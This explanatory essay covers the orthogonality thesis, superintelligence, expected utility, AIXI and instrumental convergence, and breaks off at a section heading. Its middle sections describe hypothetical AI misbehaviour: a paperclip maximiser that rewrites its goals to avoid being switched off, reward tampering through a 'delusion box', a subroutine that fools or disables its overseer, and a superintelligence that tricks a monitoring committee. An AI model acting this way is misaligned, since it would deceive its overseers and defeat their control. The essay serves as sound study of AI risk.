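# The orthogonality thesis and how it makes a superintelligence seem intelligible

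## Why is a mind far smarter than ours hard to think about?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an artificial mind with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is part of a debate about whether machines much more intelligent than people would pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Everyone in that debate has to reason about a mind that would, by definition, out-think them, and the thesis is part of a method for doing so.

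The worry about such machines is much older than the thesis. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing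 would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He already saw that control depended on the machine's aim, which he treated as something designers supply in addition to its intelligence.

A mind far smarter than ours is now usually called a superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted by the philosophers Müller and Cannon in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier version, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they don't qualify either, because their parts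 aren't integrated enough to form one intellect and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Since the definition concerns only performance, it leaves open what kind of hardware or tissue the intellect runs on and whether it has conscious experience, and a superintelligence could work nothing like a human brain.

### Vinge's difficulty

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, ran into this problem when writing science fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" was about artificially amplified intelligence, and the natural sequel was a story about the first amplified human. Vinge never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." LessWrong's *Vinge law* page reprints Vinge's account. It also includes a restatement by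 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who says that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

To write out a character's reasoning, an author has to produce that reasoning first, so the character can't be smarter than the author in that respect. The author can say that the heroine is a genius or that she has cured a disease, but this doesn't show the reader the thinking behind her results.

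Writers can partly get around Campbell's objection by taking more time. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But this works for only one sort of superior mind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the name "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is more than just fast. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. Presumably it would not. A patient novelist can imitate the weak sort, but Campbell's objection applies in full to the strong sort. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak sort.

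Once such minds start making the inventions and the decisions, a forecaster faces the same problem as the novelist, because predicting an invention in detail comes close to inventing it. Vinge remarked that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a "singularity", a point where existing models fail and new ones have to take over, and he reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology seriously had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he described some workarounds. A writer can keep a story intelligible by having a huge disaster set technology back, or by forcing the superhuman minds offstage; Vinge's own space operas take place in a galaxy whose regions limit how far progress can go. Good had drawn a similar line in 1965. He thought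 that a theory of the human brain would partly explain the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Of the later ones, designed by machines, he wrote: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### The machine as a person, and the machine as a blank

People tend to make one of two opposite mistakes in response to this difficulty. Some picture the machine as a very clever person, because a human mind is the only kind they know from the inside.

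Bostrom explains why it is tempting to think of other minds as humanlike by imagining a space of all possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem to us about as different as two personalities can be, but in that space they are close neighbours. An observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose, and a microscope would show the same types of neuron in the same layers. (Bostrom concedes that a difference that looks small can still matter a lot to how a brain functions.) People judge how different minds are by comparing humans with one another. This works well among humans, since one person can usually guess what another wants by asking what he or she would want in the other's place. It misleads people about things that aren't human, as when someone says that a car "didn't want to start" or credits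 a primitive chatbot, such as the 1960s program ELIZA, with understanding.

Yudkowsky, in an example that Bostrom quotes, describes the covers of old pulp magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. He guesses that the artist never asked why a giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would desire a human woman. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman that any onlooker would notice, when it depends on the onlooker's mind. People can easily make the same mistake about machines. Someone who hates servitude may think that hatefulness is a property of servitude itself, so that any sufficiently clever servant would notice it and revolt. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky helped to found, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction because the idea assumes that an AI would develop a primate's resentment of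 low tribal status. The group thought indifference to human beings was the more plausible danger.

Vinge arguably made the same mistake. He argued, against Good, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits or chimpanzees. He was inferring how a machine would treat us from how one evolved animal treats others. In 2003 Bostrom granted that humans are rarely willing slaves, but he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. He thought a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips was just as possible.

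Bostrom goes further and says that an AI could be less like us than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or offspring, and a member of a social species might also resent free-riders or care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of this. The image of a space of possible minds supports that claim, but it only shows how much minds could vary, not which ones engineers will actually build. Good thought that man would probably build the machine "in his own image".

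The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody can say anything about such a mind. One participant in a mailing-list discussion could not see how "anyone who goes on two legs can sensibly speculate" about superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Re: The Singularity* (1998), asked what would count as a sensible speculation. Another claim in the discussion was that a posthuman whose actions a person could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that a "vast region of predictability" lies between the wind-up toy and the incomprehensible. Much of ordinary life falls in that region. For example, a dog can learn that a suitcase in the hall means its owner is leaving, even though it has no idea why the owner is flying to a conference.

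Vinge gave some ground on this. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if perhaps slowly, and Vinge, answering critics in 1998, admitted to having no "killer argument" against it. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but the claim he was prepared to defend was milder: they would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, declared himself mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. (The word did come back. Five years later Vinge told Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it.)

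If the stronger version were right and people could know nothing about such a mind, they would have no reason to build it one way rather than another, and Good's advice about the machines' aim would be useless. Under the milder version, people can know some things about the mind but not others, and they have to find out which. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, takes the milder view that a person cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do but is not "epistemically helpless" about it.

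Both mistakes seem to rest on the assumption that understanding a mind requires simulating it in one's own head. On that assumption, anyone who cannot simulate the superior mind must either simulate a human one in its place or give up. But people often manage without simulating the other mind. A client who could never follow a tax accountant's reasoning can still expect a smaller tax bill, because the client knows what the reasoning is for and has some confidence in the accountant's skill.

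### Ends, means and expected utility

To use that kind of knowledge, one has to keep purposes and skills apart, and philosophy and economics have terms for this. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom gives the example of filling out a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. A rough test is to imagine that the activity no longer helped to achieve the other goal. If a toothache stopped for good and the tooth turned out to be sound, the patient would cancel the dentist appointment, so the appointment was an instrumental goal. Being free of pain is a better candidate for a final goal, since most people want it whether or not it leads to anything further. The same activity can be either kind of goal, depending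 on the person. Running is a final goal for someone who does it for pleasure, but an instrumental one for someone who does it on doctor's orders.

In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reason, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whatever the ends are. Two people may study the same railway timetable with equal competence, one to visit his mother and the other to escape his creditors. Their competence does not determine where either of them wants to go.

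Real agents have several goals at once and act without knowing how things will turn out, so decision theory, the formal study of choice, puts the matter in numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is then the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

expected utility of an action = (probability of outcome 1 × utility of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × utility of outcome 2) + …

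According to the theory, a rational agent picks the action for which this sum is highest. Suppose a traveller has to get to the airport. The bus is cheap and gets her there in time on 80 per cent of days. The taxi does so on 95 per cent, but she minds the fare enough to take 10 points off any outcome that includes it.

| | Utility if she catches the flight | Utility if she misses it | Probability of catching it | Expected utility |
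|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80 |
| Taxi | 90 | −10 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−10) = 85 |

She should take the taxi. If she then learns that roadworks have cut the taxi's chances to 85 per cent but left the bus lane clear, the taxi's expected utility drops to 75, below the bus's 80, and she should take the bus. Better information has changed her plan but not what she wants. If instead the original odds hold but she dreads the trip, so that missing the flight is worth 100 to her and catching it 0, with the same 10 points off for the taxi fare, the bus scores 20 and the taxi −5. Her choice has changed because her utilities did, while her knowledge and arithmetic stayed the same. The probabilities represent her beliefs about the world and the utilities represent her goals, and the formula lets either change without the other.

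Müller and Cannon point out that this theory is normative, meaning that it describes how a rational agent should choose. People often choose otherwise, so the theory is of little use for predicting what they will do. Using it to predict what a machine will do requires assuming that the machine would come closer to the ideal than people do.

Bostrom avoids Vinge's difficulty by describing the superior mind as very powerful instrumental reason joined to a separate set of final goals, which could be almost anything if the orthogonality thesis is true. People believe they understand instrumental reason from their own planning, so they can ask what an extremely good planner would do to achieve a given goal, or nearly any goal, without having to follow its thoughts.

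## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what are the arguments for it?

Besides the plain wording, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, Bostrom gives the thesis a formal one: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal means at right angles. Bostrom has in mind a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where each point is a possible agent and its position on one axis tells you nothing about its position on the other. (Goals have no natural order, as numbers do, so the picture is a loose one.)

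The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to Bostrom's 2003 essay. In 2012 he added an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi for ever. Nobody would expect great intelligence to lead to goals like these, so an AI that had one would show clearly that an agent's intelligence need not determine its goals. Bostrom also thinks that such simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than a human-like set of values.

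### What the qualifying phrases concede

"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, because they would take too much memory, and even simple goals may need some processing power before they can guide a system's decisions. An intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might also not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

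Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but concedes that it is false if "taken literally". He excludes from the thesis every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that a description would fill five planets. He does not exclude impossible goals, since an agent can try to refute a basic law of logic even though it will fail.

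These exceptions are narrow, and none of them covers the paperclip maximiser. But a reader commenting on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which Yudkowsky edited, suspected that there could be more. Defenders of the thesis had told this reader that circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, do not count as a goal. The reader wondered what else might be excluded once people understand intelligence better. If "any goal" just means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition and no longer interesting.

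The phrase "in principle" makes the thesis a claim about which agents are possible. It is true if at least one agent is possible for each combination of intelligence level and final goal, even if nobody is likely to build that agent.

"Freely vary" is harder to interpret. It could suggest that a single agent can become more intelligent while keeping the same goal, but Armstrong declines to defend that. He claims only that agents with the various combinations of intelligence and goals could exist. He concentrates on the intelligent ones because it is easy to make an agent less intelligent.

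Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) identify another ambiguity in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The thesis might mean that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, or only that each pairing is possible in some environment. They argue against the first, stronger reading by imagining a paperclip maximiser that is still weaker than its programmers, who will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give real weight to what they want, because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips than being switched off would. This works only if the programmers can see at least part of the utility function. A less intelligent machine would not have thought of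 it, so in this environment the machine's goal depends on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis holds for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, since it doesn't need to reassure anyone.

### How much the definition settles

Part of the thesis follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as roughly instrumental reason. If intelligence is skill at finding means to whatever ends an agent has, any level of it is compatible with any end. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which rejects the thesis as unrealistic, points out that classical decision theory also assumes this separation, since it treats what an agent knows and what it values as independent variables. In the traveller's choice between the bus and the taxi, for example, her probabilities could change without her utilities changing.

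The definition does not show that a physical machine could combine great planning skill with a given goal, or that the process that produced the skill would leave the goal open. Suppose a driving examiner defines a good driver as someone who reliably reaches whatever destination they pick. Good driving is then consistent with any destination, but there may not be a road to every destination, and people may not be able to learn to drive well without coming to prefer some places to others. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky says he means the claim to be true in practice, not by definition.

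Many philosophers use words like "rational" in a broader sense that covers an agent's ends as well. John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) gives the example of someone whose great wish is to count every blade of grass on earth. A philosopher may call that person irrational, while an economist, who does not judge motives, would call them as rational as anyone else. Bostrom uses the narrower sense because he wants to know what different systems would do. Yudkowsky defends this choice by imagining an agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures for capturing a star's energy. Refusing to call it intelligent because its goals are foolish would not make it less powerful.

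Bostrom illustrates the difference with a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and argues that it is irrational.

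Bostrom takes no side on that. The man could still be an excellent planner who compares surgeons, checks the calendar and arrives on time, so he need not be unintelligent. Bostrom argues likewise that even if a fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, a machine could lack whatever faculty that requires and still plan superbly. This assumes that the missing faculty is separate from skill at planning. Someone who thinks good enough reasoning would cure the man of his indifference will reject that assumption. The imaginary case shows what it would be to have the skill without the faculty, but it can't show that the two are separate in every kind of mind.

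### Hume, and how to do without him

David Hume separated reason from desire in a similar way. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), reproduced by Hume Texts Online, he argues that a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, such as a burglar who isn't there, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion, so Hume holds that it is not unreasonable to prefer the world's destruction to a scratch on the finger.

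The Humean theory of motivation is the view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom uses it to answer an objection, which Danaher spells out. Suppose that certain true beliefs, perhaps including the belief that cruelty is wrong, motivate anyone who holds them, and that more intelligent agents have more true beliefs. Then a sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire the motivating beliefs, and its goals will not be arbitrary. The objection appeals most to moral realists, who think that there are moral truths for such an agent to discover. If Hume is right, the objection fails because no belief motivates by itself.

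Philosophers still dispute the Humean theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true without it.

An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs moved it to do. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to answer that moral beliefs would override those desires. To rule out the paperclip maximiser this way, the realist has to claim that moral beliefs override desires of any strength in every possible mind. Motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it, usually requires only some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. Many people believe that they ought to give more to charity, feel slightly motivated to do so, and keep the money.

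It's also possible that high intelligence does not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Danaher finds this reply harder to defeat. He compares it to Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution rewards survival, and that some false beliefs might help a creature survive. A planner likewise needs true beliefs only where they help it get what it wants. One objection is that engineers will presumably try to build AIs that form true beliefs, and that a machine that deals with people will need to know what they think is right. Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maximiser could predict exactly what humans will say about goodness without ever using the idea to choose what to do. Some would deny that such a machine really understands morality, but if it plans just as well without that understanding, that is enough for Bostrom's thesis.

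Finally, an AI might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and then a theory about human beliefs and desires would not apply to it. Danaher finds this hard to imagine. This reply also seems the weakest of the three, because Bostrom says it works only if such a system could be built to pursue any given final goal, which is close to the thesis itself.

Each reply, if it succeeds, removes an objection to the thesis, but none shows that the agents are possible. Armstrong tries to show that they are.

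### Armstrong's first step: ideal agents

Armstrong defends a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He avoids the debate about moral realism because he thinks evidence can't currently settle it. He argues for this claim first for idealised agents, then for agents that could physically exist, and then for agents that humans could build.

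His main idealised agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a learning agent. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. For a chess player, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

AIXI does not know what sort of world it is in. It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs and throws out those that contradict what it has seen so far. Each remaining program q gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI then chooses the plan with the highest score:

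score of a plan = sum, over every remaining program q, of 2^−ℓ(q) × (r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m)

Here k is the current cycle, m is AIXI's last cycle, and the r's are the rewards that program q would output if AIXI followed the plan.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter one counts four times as much. Pressing the left button earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is true, and pressing the right button earns 3 if the longer program is true. Otherwise, each button earns nothing. In units of 1/4,096, the left button scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right button scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI presses the left one. If a new observation then rules out the shorter program, AIXI switches to the right.

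AIXI uses the expected-utility sum again, with a fixed rule for the beliefs, but leaves the utilities open. Armstrong's argument relies on this openness. Whenever someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can turn the measurement into a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue that goal by the same method as any other. He also offers a second ideal agent, a version of "Laplace's demon", in which a supercomputer outside the universe knows the laws of physics, calculates the future, and advises an obedient agent inside.

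One problem with the AIXI version is that Armstrong calls AIXI the best possible reward maximiser, which needs qualifying. AIXI's starting beliefs depend on the lengths of programs, and those depend on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct languages that make AIXI perform badly. In one of them, AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward for ever. As long as the routine brings tolerable rewards, AIXI sticks to it and never discovers its mistake. It can then score close to the minimum on the measure of intelligence it was supposed to maximise, if that measure is based on a more sensible language. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, state the optimality result more carefully, saying that no agent has a higher expected reward when one averages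 over all computable worlds with AIXI's own weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent that explores more can avoid some of the trouble. All this does little harm to Armstrong's argument, because the fault lies in AIXI's starting beliefs and could cripple the agent whatever its rewards were for.

The reward is the more serious problem. AIXI maximises a number that arrives on an input channel, and that number is only a stand-in for paperclips. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving an agent a "delusion box" that lets it control its own inputs. LessWrong's *delusion box* explains that a reward learner with this box would set its input to the maximum and ignore the effect on the outside world. So an AIXI rewarded for paperclips and an AIXI rewarded for human happiness arguably have the same final goal, a high number,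 and differ only in what they have to do to get it, until one of them finds a way to tamper with the signal. Miller and colleagues similarly say that if an agent interferes with its own progress meter, people were wrong about what its final goal was.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) partly repair this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions and prove that an optimal policy exists for them. These functions score the whole history of the agent's actions and inputs, so the agent no longer needs a reward signal. But they still don't score the state of the world itself, so false inputs could earn a high score. Yudkowsky accepts that AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, cannot easily be adapted to care about diamonds in its environment. He replies that the thesis requires only one workable design for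 each goal, which need not be AIXI. Laplace's demon does better than AIXI here because, by stipulation, it calculates how many paperclips there will actually be.

### Second step: agents that could exist in our world

No computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation, and the demon is outside the universe. Hutter reports that a scaled-down approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being told the rules. This program exists, and it tries to maximize whatever score the game supplies, but it is nowhere near superintelligent.

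To argue that a superintelligent machine with goal G is possible, Armstrong imagines a super-agent that has this goal and AIXI's unlimited resources. Its task is to design the most effective machine for achieving G that could exist in our world. If it can succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

The argument depends on that "if". A perfect search would find the best machine with goal G, but that machine might not be very good, and the thought experiment gives no independent reason to think it would be. Armstrong's stronger point is that anyone who claims no effective real-world agent could pursue G must also accept that a human society would fail to design one, even with enormous resources and a million years. They must accept that no course of training or evolution could ever produce one. They must also accept that even a rich and highly motivated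 society could not achieve G by its own efforts, since Armstrong counts the society itself as an agent.

The last of these does look absurd. People have put great skill into almost every sort of project, and Armstrong notes that a threat would be motive enough. But a society that made paperclips under threat would have survival as its final goal and paperclips only as an instrumental one. It would show that intelligence can be used to make paperclips. The orthogonality thesis also requires us to suppose that an agent could use the same intelligence to make paperclips for their own sake.

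### Third step: agents that humans could build

For human-level AIs, Armstrong begins with designs that contain an explicit utility function. If engineers can give such a machine one utility function, they can give it a different one. He relies little on this argument, because neural networks and human brains have no separate component that holds a utility function.

Armstrong's main evidence is the variety of human goals. There have been religious saints, serial killers, foot-fetishists and conceptual artists, and he thinks that if engineers can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with any goal that some human has had. People's instrumental goals vary even more, since someone with a gun to his head will do almost anything, with his intelligence intact. Armstrong therefore suggests an AI that works by a similar threat, in which a simple subroutine measures progress towards a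 goal G and punishes or erases a much cleverer subroutine whenever progress is too slow.

That machine has the same weakness as AIXI. The clever part wants to survive and has no interest in G, so it could do just as well by fooling or disabling the simple part. Armstrong expects that a human-like subroutine would eventually adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. But this is a guess about one kind of mind, and the more intelligent the clever part is, the less one would want to rely on the simple part's threat to control it.

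Armstrong considers two claims that contradict the orthogonality thesis for superintelligent AIs. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the more modest claim that large categories of goals are out of reach. Against convergence, he argues that designers who want their machine to have a goal G would try hard to stop it from drifting to another, and that convergence requires them to fail for nearly every G, even when they foresee the danger. This shows only that designers would resist the drift, not that they would succeed, but Armstrong adds that if they do fail, there is no obvious reason why their mistakes should all lead to the same few goals. He also quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to become before it began to feed the hungry. This joke is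 a weaker argument and proves little, since a chess program has no information about hunger. Armstrong admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker than his case against convergence.

His most interesting argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose people connect one to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what would happen if it took each of several actions, then picks the one that best achieves G. Together they form a superintelligent system that pursues G. Someone who denies the thesis therefore seems to have to say that nobody can build an Oracle. But any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be odd if a machine could do this only when pursuing certain goals.

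The combined system may be less capable than it sounds. If the human-level AI thinks up the possible actions, the system can choose only among plans that a human-level mind could invent. If the Oracle thinks them up, it is doing much more than answering factual questions, and an opponent can ask again whether it would do this for any G. The argument still makes the thesis harder to deny, because the opponent has to explain how a goal could get into a system that makes predictions.

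Armstrong also imagines a committee of human-level AIs that checks a superintelligence's every move and keeps it working towards G. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick or seduce any committee. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AIs that humans could build, not to have proved it. For those AIs he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible final goals.

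### Possible, efficient and easy

People who argue about the thesis often have different claims in mind. The table lists four of them, using the paperclip maximiser as the example.

| Version | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser contains no contradiction | A proof that great skill at planning entails some other final goal |
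| Physical possibility | Such a machine could exist in our universe | A reason why no physical system could combine that skill with that goal |
| Strong form | Such a machine need be no less capable than one with another goal, apart from the difficulty of making paperclips | A handicap that comes from having the goal |
| Practical ease | Engineers who could build a superintelligence could easily give it this goal | Evidence that engineers cannot reliably install the goals they choose |

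Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis says that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than the goal itself makes it. He imagines an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for the plans that produce a lot, and they would still remember to harvest food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and use the same answers. If the alien instead offered to pay for something impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, neither people nor an agent that wanted this for its own sake could do it.

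The example answers the worry about the threatened society, provided that wanting paperclips for their own sake carries no penalty. Yudkowsky describes a penalty in which an agent might keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and that defect might make it worse at everything else. People who made paperclips only for money would not have the defect and would outperform the agent.

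The enormous size of the space of possible minds is not enough to show that there is no penalty. Yudkowsky points out that the same reasoning would show that some possible mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect that mind to be bad at many things. In his view, goals are different because an agent's ranking of outcomes is not a prediction, so a preference for paperclips doesn't make its forecasts less accurate the way a false belief about arithmetic does.

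Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Arbital that Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high, even for a version that let the paperclip maximiser be only half as efficient as its rivals. He suggested that some useful algorithms might naturally optimise an agent's sensory inputs, so an agent with goals about the outside world would have to spend some of its resources redirecting those algorithms. He also suggested that a system might be unable to do much general-purpose thinking without taking its goal into account, in which case complex goals would take more resources to pursue. The only robust argument he saw for the thesis was about agents with unlimited computing power, and it does not address efficiency.

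Christiano did not find these possibilities comforting, because he thought they were more likely to count against "human values" than against paperclips. In his simple model of a race between two projects whose productivity varies a good deal by luck, a 5 per cent handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 50 to about 48 per cent, a loss he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

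Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. The thesis also leaves open which goals a superintelligence is likely to have. Armstrong thinks it matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that they cannot count on high intelligence to produce good goals, and will have to work carefully to put them in.

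## How does separating means from ends let us predict a mind we cannot follow?

A person who knows what a skilled agent wants can often predict how its efforts will end without being able to predict any of the steps. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a weak chess player watching the champion Garry Kasparov play Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. To guess either man's next move, the weak player can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because he expects the game to finish in one of the many positions that count as a Kasparov win. A draw or a defeat would be evidence against that belief. The more probability he puts on a win, the better a player he takes Kasparov to be.

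Most forecasts start from the present and calculate forward, as an astronomer does to predict where the planets will be. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the case of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had set out from a different part of town. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets.

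To predict the outcome, we therefore need to know someone's goal and that they have enough skill to reach it. If the friend secretly wants the visitor to miss the flight, her knowledge of the streets makes a missed flight more likely. If she means well but always gets lost, her good intentions don't help much. How much skill is enough depends on the task. Kasparov had enough to beat Mr. G, but not enough to beat Deep Blue in 1997.

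Arbital calls the observer's position "Vingean uncertainty". When people consider a sufficiently intelligent program, they become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. To show that these are separate beliefs, the entry describes an observer who assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The observer expects the same moves from both programs with the same probabilities, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought very unlikely, he assumes it is better than he had realised, whereas if RandomBlue makes it, he assumes it is a bad move picked by chance.

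An observer with unlimited computing power could not be in this situation, because he could work out where every sequence of moves leads. The situation also doesn't arise in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and a cleverer opponent can't improve on it.

### When nobody knows the goal

The rules of chess define winning, and the visitor knows where he asked to go. People might be sure of a superintelligence's skill but know nothing about its goal. Bostrom suggests three ways of predicting its behaviour.

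One way to predict a superintelligence's behavior is to rely on the competence of its designers. If they can reliably give a machine the goal they choose, anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict something about the machine before it exists. A second way relies on inheritance. A machine made by copying a particular human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after upgrades make it superintelligent, though Bostrom warns that the copying or the upgrades could corrupt them. A third way is to look for "convergent instrumental reasons", which are reasons an agent would have for doing something under any of a wide range of final goals.

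We have to rely mostly on convergent reasons to predict such a mind. The designers' competence helps only if engineers can install the goals they choose, and the orthogonality thesis does not imply that they can. Inheritance helps only when a mind is copied from a brain, which is not how companies build AI systems today. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal can use only convergent reasons to predict what it will do. Bostrom adds that these reasons become a better guide as the agent becomes more intelligent, because it is more likely to notice them. If he is right, greater intelligence makes a mind harder to follow step by step but easier to predict in this one respect.

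A passenger who doesn't know where the driver is going can still expect a stop for fuel if the tank is nearly empty and the journey is long. Arbital gives the example of people who find a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and that something intelligent designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for. The companion entry *Instrumental convergence* explains the guess in terms of probability. Many different goals would lead the aliens to the same strategy, so the strategy is likely even if each goal is not. Suppose there are 100 goals the aliens might have, all equally likely, and 90 of them call for efficient cables. An observer can be 90 per cent confident of finding cables while giving each goal only a 1 per cent chance. The calculation depends on knowing which goals are possible and how likely each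 one is, and critics have focused on this requirement.

### Five goals that most goals lead to

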